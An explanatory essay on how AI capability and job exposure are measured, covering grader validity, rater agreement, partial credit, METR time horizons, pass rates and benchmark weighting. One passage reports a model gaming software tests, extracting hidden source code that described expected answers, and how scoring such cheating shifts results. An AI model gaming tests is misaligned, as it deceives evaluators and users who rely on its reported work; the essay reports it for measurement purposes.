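Programming has the best-developed automatic graders, because a program can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains real problems from open-source projects, and a solution passes if it satisfies the project's tests. The evaluation group METR compared those passes with the judgment of four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. The maintainers came from three of the projects and reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

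METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The adjustment used human-written contributions as a baseline, since maintainers don't judge those consistently either. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

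The AI systems were from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the exact rate is probably outdated. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what AI can do. A firm might accept much more AI-written code if it let the AI revise the code after review, though a person would have to spend time on the reviews.

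Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a valid solution that works differently. To allow for both kinds of error, a tester should have people examine some of the failures as well as some of the passes. If $P$ is the automatic pass rate, $g_1$ the share of passes that people accept and $g_0$ the share of failures that they accept, the share of acceptable work is

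$$q = P g_1 + (1-P)\, g_0$$

In a hypothetical case where 60% of the code passes, and half of the passes and a tenth of the failures are acceptable, $q$ is 34%. The tester has to repeat the check for each new AI system, because a system trained heavily to pass tests may produce more code that passes but that nobody wants.

### How often benchmark papers check their graders

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Twenty-six of them reported no chance-corrected agreement between graders. That share isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different problems, and five of the 55 had nothing to grade. But the 26 include papers that introduced widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench.

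Many of these benchmarks use a fixed rule, so there is no second grader to compare it with. A rule can be consistently wrong. If the rule for "What is the capital of France?" is that the answer must contain the word "Paris", then "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" passes. In one test of airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Another study that Caban cites compared several graders with two people, who agreed with each other at 0.84 after correction for chance. Word matching scored 0.05, a single AI model 0.57 and a panel of three AI models 0.43, so a panel isn't always better than one good grader.

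Caban had three AI models check the classification of the 55 papers, and the result illustrates that AI judges do well on facts printed in a paper. Agreement was high (0.83) on which statistic a paper reported, but much lower (0.54) on whether the statistic was suitable. An automated search found no match in the paper for 8–10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence.

The audit recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 when a score is used to decide whether a system can be deployed. These are conventions, and the second is Caban's own proposal. A low alpha can mean that the graders have no common standard. When three psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health, their alpha was −0.20, which means they agreed less than they would have by chance. They may have been answering different questions, and hiring more psychiatrists would have made the average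 steadier without fixing that.

### A procedure for using several judges

All raters should answer the same written question, which should specify the AI system, the tools it may use and the standard the work must meet. For the bookkeeping clerks, it might be "Would the firm's accountant accept this system's reconciliation without corrections?" The raters should be people and models likely to make different mistakes, such as a few experienced clerks, a few AI engineers, and AI models from several companies and generations. Averaging the ratings within each group before combining the groups keeps nine AI models from outweighing three clerks just because the models cost less.

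All the raters should score the same random sample of tasks without seeing each other's answers. They can divide up the remaining tasks. Similarly, at least two people should grade some of the work that the automatic grader has scored, without knowing who or what produced it. Hiding file names may not be enough to conceal the source. In GDPval, experts could sometimes guess it because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

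Evaluators should publish the individual scores along with the chance-corrected agreement, and read the tasks on which the raters differ most. In the Civil Service study these were mostly clerical tasks, which about half the models scored near zero and the others scored high. The models had interpreted the instructions differently, typically about whether a person had to be physically involved. An average of 0.5 would match neither interpretation, so it is better to rewrite the question and ask again. If raters still disagree once the question is clear, the tasks should stay in the data, because removing them can change the result. Leaving out the occupations that divided the Austrian experts nearly doubled the high-risk share.

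The next step is to test some of the predictions. If raters expect AI to produce acceptable work on 50 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and graders accept 35, the raters are about 15 percentage points too optimistic on average, give or take roughly 10 points because of the sample size. This is the most direct way to estimate the raters' shared error, provided that the graders don't share it. The correction may not hold for tasks that nobody can test. Experts who estimate the risk of a rare disaster can't check their estimates this way.

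Finally, analysts should calculate the headline share separately for each rater or group of raters. Suppose practitioners' ratings give the clerks a score of 0.45, engineers' 0.6 and AI models' 0.75. The average is 0.6, so at a cut-off of 0.5 all 1.6 million clerks count as exposed, and the headline share doesn't show that the groups disagree. With separate calculations, the clerks add about one percentage point to the share under the engineers' and AI models' ratings and nothing under the practitioners'. Repeating this for every occupation gives readers a range for the headline share.

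Henseke and colleagues did this for each of their estimates, and the disagreement mattered far more for some than for others. Since 2022, pay in the more exposed British occupations has fallen relative to pay in the less exposed ones, whichever of the nine models rated the tasks (though the decline began before ChatGPT). For job vacancies, once they allowed for remote work, ratings from seven models gave a clear positive relationship with exposure, and ratings from the other two gave a small negative one. Disagreement between the raters, which a study with only one rater would have missed, made up 98% of the uncertainty in that result.

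## Setting partial credit and cut-offs

Raters can agree about what AI can do with a clerk's invoices and still disagree about whether the clerk is exposed. Suppose AI could halve the time it takes to match invoices to payments, but only with software, not yet built, that connects it to the firm's accounting system. An analyst has to decide how much credit (δ) to give that speed-up and how high the clerk's total score must be for the clerk to count as exposed. Evidence about AI can inform these decisions but can't settle them, and they can change the reported share of exposed workers more than tenfold.

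### Zero, half or full credit

Many later studies inherited their partial credit and cut-offs from Eloundou and colleagues. Raters in that study judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Tasks that failed this test went into class E0. Tasks that passed with an ordinary chat window went into E1, those that needed further software built on the model into E2, and those that needed image capabilities into E3. The study then treated E3 as part of E2.

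Requiring a tool to halve the time a task takes is also a cut-off, since a tool that saves 45% gets the same score as one that saves none. Eloundou and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted a rule that raters could easily interpret, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

They summarized the ratings with three measures, which differ only in the credit for E2 tasks:

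| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | Workers with more than half their tasks exposed | Occupations past the 50% mark | Average score of an occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α) | 3% | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| Half (β) | 19% | 21.6% | 0.30 |
| Full (ζ) | 49% | 47.3% | 0.46 |

Eloundou and colleagues report a similar range in the version that *Science* published in 2024, where the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected is 1.8% with simple interfaces and just over 46% with current and likely future software. The cut-off matters about as much as the credit. With half credit, 19% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed, but 80% have at least a tenth exposed.

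The zero-credit figure depends on a less reliable judgment than the full-credit one. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human raters' was 0.22 when only E1 counted and 0.65 when E2 also counted fully. Their rates of agreement were much closer, at 81% and 82% of tasks, but both put only about one task in seven in E1, so they would have agreed on roughly 75% by chance when only E1 counted. Raters could tell fairly well whether AI might help with a task, but not whether the AI would need extra software to do so.

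Half credit looks like a safe compromise, but it works oddly with a cut-off of one half. Let $a$ be the share of an occupation's work in E1 and $b$ the share in E2. The occupation exceeds 0.5 when

$$\delta > \frac{0.5 - a}{b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, the occupation counts only if δ is more than 0.57, so half credit excludes all its workers and a credit of 0.6 includes them all. If every task needs further software, the score at half credit is exactly 0.5, and the workers count if the cut-off is "at least half" but not if it is "more than half".

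### Rating the tasks again in 2026

Mouchel and colleagues had each of seven models, from six developers, rate every occupation-task pair. All seven are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The rubric kept the four classes but described a 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts. That system has no custom connection to a firm's internal systems, so a task that needs one belongs in E2, the class for cases where "it is easy to imagine additional software" that would halve the time the task takes.

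Each model rated the tasks twice. In one run it received only the rubric, the occupation and the task. In the other it also received up to five passages from recent news and research, six facts about working conditions from O\*NET, and an instruction to divide the task into two to five parts and label the whole task by the part that takes up most of the time. With this instruction, a task that consists mostly of site inspections doesn't count as exposed just because it includes a quick drafting step.

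Mouchel and colleagues also combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a plain average. The other was a weighted average, with weights chosen to bring the scores as close as possible to recorded use of Claude, which they call calibration. At half credit and a cut-off of 0.5, these are the numbers of US workers in exposed occupations:

| | Plain average | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
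| Without context | 69.0 million (52.8%) | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| With context | 39.0 million (29.9%) | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

GPT-4's 2023 ratings give 36.2 million (27.7%), so the new ratings can nearly double that number or reduce it by a sixth. Adding context lowered the count a great deal, but Mouchel and colleagues added all three parts of the context at once, so they can't tell which part lowered it.

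Calibration lowered the count because most tasks have no recorded Claude use, which makes the mixture of models with the lowest scores the best fit. Qwen3, the strictest of the seven, got 51% of the weight and two others got none. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the plain average to anyone who wants to describe what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

### Why the two indices change places

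Mouchel and colleagues stored the ratings, so they could recalculate everything for other values of δ without running the models again. The table shows the number of workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5, and gives the average exposure of all workers in brackets. Both new indices in the table use context.

| δ | 2023 ratings | New, plain average | New, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
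| 0 | 5.5 (0.15) | 13.9 (0.23) | 8.6 (0.17) |
| 0.25 | 10.5 (0.25) | 23.9 (0.27) | 16.8 (0.21) |
| 0.5 | 36.2 (0.35) | 39.0 (0.31) | 30.1 (0.26) |
| 0.75 | 61.5 (0.45) | 46.0 (0.35) | 38.0 (0.30) |
| 1 | 74.1 (0.56) | 48.7 (0.39) | 45.0 (0.34) |

The calibrated index counts more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do when future software gets no credit, but fewer when it gets half credit or more. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models, when given context, put only 12% to 24% there. Six of the seven new models also put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4's 13.5%. The 2023 index therefore starts lower and rises faster as δ increases.

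The calibrated index moved tasks both down and up. Of the tasks GPT-4 had put in E2, it moved 41% to E0 and 18% to E1, and left the rest. For lawyers, presenting cases to juries moved to E0 and preparing legal briefs to E1. Some of the moves to E1 may reflect the new rubric, because the 2026 system comes with browsing and office tools that a 2023 rater would have counted as further software. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with 2023 changes the rubric, the models and the prompt at once.

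At δ = 0.25, the 2023 ratings have a higher average exposure than the calibrated index (0.25 against 0.21), but the index puts 6 million more workers above the cut-off because it spreads occupations further apart. At half credit, paralegals rise from 0.53 in the 2023 ratings to 0.86 in the index and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05. As with the 0.7 cut-off in the older studies, the number of workers above the cut-off can depend more on the shape of the distribution than on its average.

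Mouchel and colleagues found that, for every δ they tried, both new indices with context match recorded Claude use by occupation better than the 2023 ratings do. The indices' advantage is largest when only E1 counts. The ranking of occupations is less stable. The calibrated index and the 2023 ratings rank occupations very similarly at half credit or more (a correlation of 0.92), but the correlation falls to 0.54 at δ = 0.

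### Is δ a matter of fact?

Mouchel and colleagues call δ a normative choice, meaning that it depends on what the index is for and can't be settled by evidence about AI. For example, a government using the index to decide who gets retraining has reason to give future software full credit if it wants to help workers before their jobs change, but no credit if it has money only for those affected now.

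They are right about exposure today, but a claim with a date is partly a matter of fact. "Exposed by 2028" depends on how many firms will have connected AI to their systems by then, which researchers could estimate from past software projects. Even a good estimate shouldn't simply replace δ, though. Suppose an occupation has 30% of its work in E1 and 50% in E2, and there is an even chance that one software product will arrive and cover all the E2 work. With half credit, the score is 0.55 and every worker counts as exposed. But the score will actually be either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal probability, so the expected number of exposed workers is half the occupation.

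It is better to publish the headline share calculated both with no credit and with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues similarly advise publishing the results under all plausible values of δ. An analyst who publishes only the half-credit figure hides the range, which may be embarrassingly wide.

### Relative categories

A statistical agency can avoid choosing a fixed cut-off by comparing occupations only with each other. For *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five existing sources, some based on what AI could do and others on how people use it. It converted their scores to percentile ranks, summarized the ranks with two medians, and sorted occupations into four categories by clustering, which groups similar values.

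Ranks let the Bureau of Labor Statistics combine sources that use different scales, and they prevent one generous rater from raising the whole result. But the categories would stay the same even if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, so the Bureau warns that a category doesn't imply a high or low absolute level of exposure and isn't an estimate of adoption, replacement or productivity. If a newspaper added up the workers in the top category and called them "highly exposed to AI", the method wouldn't support that claim.

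Ranks also do not remove the problem of partial credit, as the correlation of 0.54 at δ = 0 shows. The agency's sources on what AI could do describe systems from mid-2023 or earlier, and most cover only language models. The categories are a reasonable way to choose which occupations to study first, but a poor measure of what AI can do in late 2026.

### Partial credit in AI tests

Someone testing AI on bookkeeping faces the same problem when the system fails only because it can't open the firm's accounting software. Unlike a rater, the tester can build the connection and run the test again. The tester can then report the measured pass rates with and without the connection instead of using δ. The tester should also report what the connection cost, because a small firm may not be able to afford it.

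Testers still have to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave the model a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the figure to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

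Scoring cheating as failure is the right rule for a claim about usable work, because a client who orders a program doesn't want one that merely fools the tests. The rule may still understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

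### How METR calculates a time horizon

These figures in hours are time horizons, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI system on each task six times. A program usually checks the result, and people review runs that look like cheating.

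METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

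The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/b}$$

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that links to METR's report. These values imply that $b$ is about 0.8. If we extend the curve, the 95% horizon is just under 4 minutes and the 99% horizon is about half a minute. The same system's horizon could therefore be about two hours or thirty seconds, depending on the success rate we require.

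METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and the half-minute figure illustrates why. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

### Recent values and their limits

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon will reach a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does. The choice between them then matters little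 for a long-term forecast but a lot for a firm deciding what to delegate this month.

The exact values are much less certain than the trend. In January METR (2026) released a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or longer. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were that long, and many of those had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. The November suite includes much longer tasks, which should improve measurements at the top of the range.

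Human times are a weak point even for shorter tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for people's failed attempts, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, because an error that makes every task look twice as long raises old and new models' horizons alike. An error that affects only the longest tasks would be worse, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out.

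A given increase in task length also doesn't add the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in that flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

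METR warns against applying the horizon to whole jobs. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than those who know it well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the more open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

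### One success or every success

A 50% success rate could mean that a system always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, or that it completes each task on half its attempts. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

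If a system has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each independent try, then over $k$ tries

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{every try succeeds}) = p^k$$

Researchers often call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. The table compares three invented systems that all average 50%, each with six tries per task. The mixed system has a 50% chance of success on each try at the uncertain third of the tasks.

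| System | At least one success in six | Success in all six |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| A third always, a third never, a third uncertain | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| Half always, half never | 50% | 50% |

Reporting only the average hides the differences between these systems, but a firm using them would notice. With the first, the firm would have to check everything, but could get nearly every task done by trying repeatedly. With the last, it could learn which half of its tasks to hand over and never check those again.

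Six successes in a row are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. A system that succeeds 90% of the time will pass all six tries on 53% of tasks, so GPT-5 would probably have failed some of the tasks it "always" completed if it had been given more tries. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time on a type of task, a tester needs about 300 independent tries without a failure.

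### Matching the cut-off to the claim

When a person reviews the work, trying AI first can save time even at a fairly low success rate. With GDPval's average times, one attempt and its review take 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so trying AI first saves time if the AI succeeds on more than 28% of tasks. A 50% time horizon is therefore strict enough for the claim "AI saves professionals time on this task", provided that reviews catch the failures and take no larger a share of the time than in GDPval.

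Work that nobody checks needs a higher cut-off. If the task takes $H$ hours by hand and a failure takes $L$ hours to fix, delegating saves time only when the success rate $p$ is above $1 - H/L$. The cut-off is 90% if fixing a mistake takes ten times as long as the task, and 99% if it takes a hundred times as long, as it might when a wrong tax return leads to an audit. The 80% horizon is too lenient for either case. A firm that plans to delegate the same task every week should also look at how often the system succeeds on every repeated attempt, not just at its average success rate.

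Counting "at least one success" as a pass suits computer-checkable mathematical proofs and attempts to break into a computer system. If each try has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent tries will succeed at least once 92% of the time. But if the AI always succeeds against 5% of targets and never against the others, 50 tries at a target are no better than one, so the tester has to try each target repeatedly rather than calculate the result from the average.

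For claims about the speed of progress, the 50% horizon is best because testers can measure it most precisely, and its doubling time is reliable even if its exact value is not. For claims about workers, the cut-off should depend on the claim's wording. "Most of this job's tasks could go twice as fast with today's AI" needs a cut-off of one half and no credit for future software, while "AI will affect some of this job once firms build the tools" needs a cut-off nearer a tenth and full credit for future software. No cut-off on these scores supports the claim that AI can replace the worker, because even a score of 1 may mean only that every task takes half as long.

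## Sampling tasks and weighting benchmarks

A tester can use a 75% pass rate on 200 bookkeeping items to estimate performance on bookkeeping in general only if they drew the items at random from a defined body of work, or know how the items differ from that work and correct for the difference.

To draw a random sample, a tester first has to define the population, for example all the work that bookkeeping clerks in the United States did last year. The tester could then pick clerks at random, pick a random hour from each clerk's year, and test the system on whatever the clerk was doing. Longer tasks would come up more often, so the plain pass rate would estimate the share of working time that goes to tasks the system can do. With 200 draws, the 95% margin of error would be

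$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

The same formula gives a margin of error of six points for 200 hand-picked items, but that margin doesn't include the bias from the tester's preference for work that fits in a file. Adding more items of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but not the bias, just as adding more raters doesn't remove an error they all share.

A tester who knows how clerks divide their time can correct for the mix of items by weighting the pass rate on each kind of work by its share of their time, as in the formula for job scores. Suppose 160 of the 200 items are reconciliations, with a pass rate of 85%, and 40 are letters to suppliers, with a pass rate of 35%. The plain average is 75%. If clerks spend equal time on the two, the corrected figure is 60%, and the margin of error grows to about eight points because 40 items now carry half the weight.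 The correction can't account for work that has no items. If clerks also spend a fifth of their time on the telephone, the overall figure could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, before sampling error.

### What agent benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 AI agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 of these to O\*NET's occupations and work activities, and human annotators agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked.

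Wang and colleagues find that computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of its work is digital. Architecture and engineering makes up 0.7% and legal work 0.3%, although about 70% of the work in each is digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, and contain very little interaction with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since benchmark builders favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

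The exact shares are uncertain. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for different figures: 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like maths and coding, and the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a benchmark once new tasks added little coverage, so they used only 300 of WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks. Their percentages therefore don't describe all 72,342 tasks. But the imbalance is far too large for these details to explain.

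A programming benchmark can still be informative about other work, because an agent that writes code can use it to clean up a ledger or search a thousand contracts, though the benchmark can't measure whether the agent knows which contract clause matters.

Matching a task to an occupation can also overstate coverage. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) groups O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis and record-keeping, and compares what a task requires with what its score checks. In 13 of the 25 public integration tasks in the software benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent could alter established content from the source data and still pass every test. One task requires a script that uploads a file of user records. Its six tests check that the script runs and writes a file to the right place, but not that the records are correct. A tester who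 counts this task as coverage of record-keeping gives weight to something the score doesn't measure.

### Writing tests for every occupation

Wan and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with EconEvals, a set of tests covering all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. They searched 4.5 million real conversations between people and chatbots for at least 50 requests matching each of O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, a level between tasks and occupations. They found enough for 143 activities, or 6.9%. They estimate that a much more expensive search of the same data would have found enough for 38.6%, so even a very large record of AI use is a poor sample of work.

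For the rest, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play a worker who describes a request that saved time on a task. They first asked for a request that saved 90–100% of the time, then lowered the figure until GPT-5.2 judged the request both realistic and answerable. This cost under $1,000 for 43 occupations, compared with their rough estimate of over $500,000 for GDPval, but it favours work that people can put into a single message. The tests also cover chatbots without tools, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's data are better. *ORQA* (2026) also covers work by occupation at scale, using questions drawn from authoritative occupational information, but these test professional knowledge rather than finished work.

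Wan and colleagues report results for 226 of their benchmarks and ten mostly inexpensive models. The generated tests ranked the models similarly for 20 activities with enough real requests and 20 without, with an average correlation of 0.86. Rankings on the occupation tests correlated at 0.67 with GDPval's. Neither correlation is precise with so few models, but they suggest that the choice of tasks matters less for ranking models than for estimating how much work a model can do. EconEvals scores can't be used for that estimate, because an AI judge only compares each answer with one from an older model, o3-mini, and doesn't assess whether an employer would accept it.

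Wan and colleagues had an AI model play a worker, split each task into steps, and estimate how many minutes a chatbot would save on each step. For a restaurant host taking reservations, a conventional rubric gave a saving of 80–100%. The step-by-step method gave 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the booking system can't update the waiting list. A task counts as exposed if a chatbot would save at least a quarter of the time it takes. At least half the tasks are exposed in 46.6% of occupations by the step-by-step method, compared with 68.7% by the rubric. Listing the steps makes the estimates easier to check, but nobody timed a real worker. Both figures also count occupations rather than workers, so the 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks count the same as an occupation with a few thousand people.

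### Four sets of weights

Even with a good sample of every kind of work, the average score depends on how much weight each kind gets. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, and a tester compares two AI systems on the main work of each occupation.

| | Test items | Workers | Weekly hours per worker on this work | Pay per hour | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 120 | 10 | 30 | $60 | 90% | 60% |
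| Bookkeeping | 60 | 60 | 10 | $20 | 50% | 80% |
| Legal drafting | 20 | 30 | 20 | $50 | 60% | 50% |

The same pass rates then give four pairs of averages:

| Weights | Programming, bookkeeping, legal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 60%, 30%, 10% | 75% | 65% |
| Employment | 10%, 60%, 30% | 57% | 69% |
| Working time | 20%, 40%, 40% | 62% | 64% |
| Wages | 30%, 20%, 50% | 67% | 59% |

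System A scores higher when results are weighted by test items or wages, and System B scores higher when they are weighted by employment or working time. Wages are the right weights for a claim about how much of employers' spending goes to work that AI can do, and working time is right for a claim about hours. Employment suits a claim about the typical worker. The number of test items suits none of these claims because it reflects only how the tester spent the budget.

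If one system were better at all three kinds of work, no set of weights could reverse the order. A tester should check for this first, because it can make an argument about weights unnecessary. The weights would still affect the average scores, though. System A's average ranges from 57% to 75%, depending on the weights.

GDPval selected occupations partly by total pay. But each occupation has five public tasks, so they all count equally in the average, regardless of how many people they employ or how much those people earn.

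### An index with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine sets of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for the November 2026 version:

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
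| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The company chose these weights, and they don't correspond to employment, hours or pay. The weights changed between June and October 2026. In the June version, agent tasks counted for 34% and general ability for 18%. Several of the tests changed too, so a model's score can rise or fall between versions even if the model hasn't changed.

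Converting scores to a common range acts as another weight. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points on the test and, at the test's published weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the lead's effect without changing the published weight.

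The total in an index of this kind doesn't show how a model scored in each area. In a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A firm that wants help with office documents and one that wants a research assistant would learn little from the total alone.

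Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular fields. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes weights that draw on a list of work activities similar to O\*NET's. AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across business software, makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index but only 5% of the legal one. These weights suit a buyer better than the general ones, but most of the tests are the same. The legal index uses HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, to represent statutory interpretation, and the finance index uses it to represent valuation, but it isn't a test of either, whatever its weight.

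### An index fitted to the results

An average is hard to calculate when different models have taken different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. Epoch AI uses results from 41 benchmarks, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. In its basic form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

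$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is the slope, which sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, while another scores 80% on the medium benchmark and 50% on a hard one. Both average 65%, but with every slope set to 1, their scores on the medium benchmark place the second model 1.39 units above the first. The formula also predicts that the first model would score 20% on the hard benchmark and the second would score 94% on the easy one.

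Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The units have no meaning outside the index, so a further 20 points doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work.

Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still determines what "capability" means. If most of them test code and mathematics, a model that is good at those subjects will score high. A negotiation benchmark whose results correlated only weakly with the others would get a shallow slope and hardly affect the index, even if negotiation took up half of everyone's working day. Reducing the results to a single number also discards any pattern of strengths. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field, and for such a model the predicted 20% in the example could be badly wrong.

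### One factor or several

How much information a single score loses depends on whether models have different strengths. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether they do, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (a model at different reasoning settings counts more than once). Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of agents that deal with customers, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

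Zhu first used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden quantities called factors. For benchmark $b$, the standardized score is

$$z_b = \lambda_{b1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{bk} f_k + e_b$$

where the $f$s are a model's values on the factors, the $\lambda$s show how strongly the benchmark depends on each, and $e_b$ is whatever is particular to that benchmark. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half the variation in that factor, so newer models tend to be better at everything.

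Zhu then removed the release-date trend from each benchmark. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is consistent with either a large effect of release date or none.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variance than random data of the same size usually would, and only one factor qualified, both before and after the date adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together, but the group also included a harder set of Terminal-Bench tasks and a test of general knowledge.

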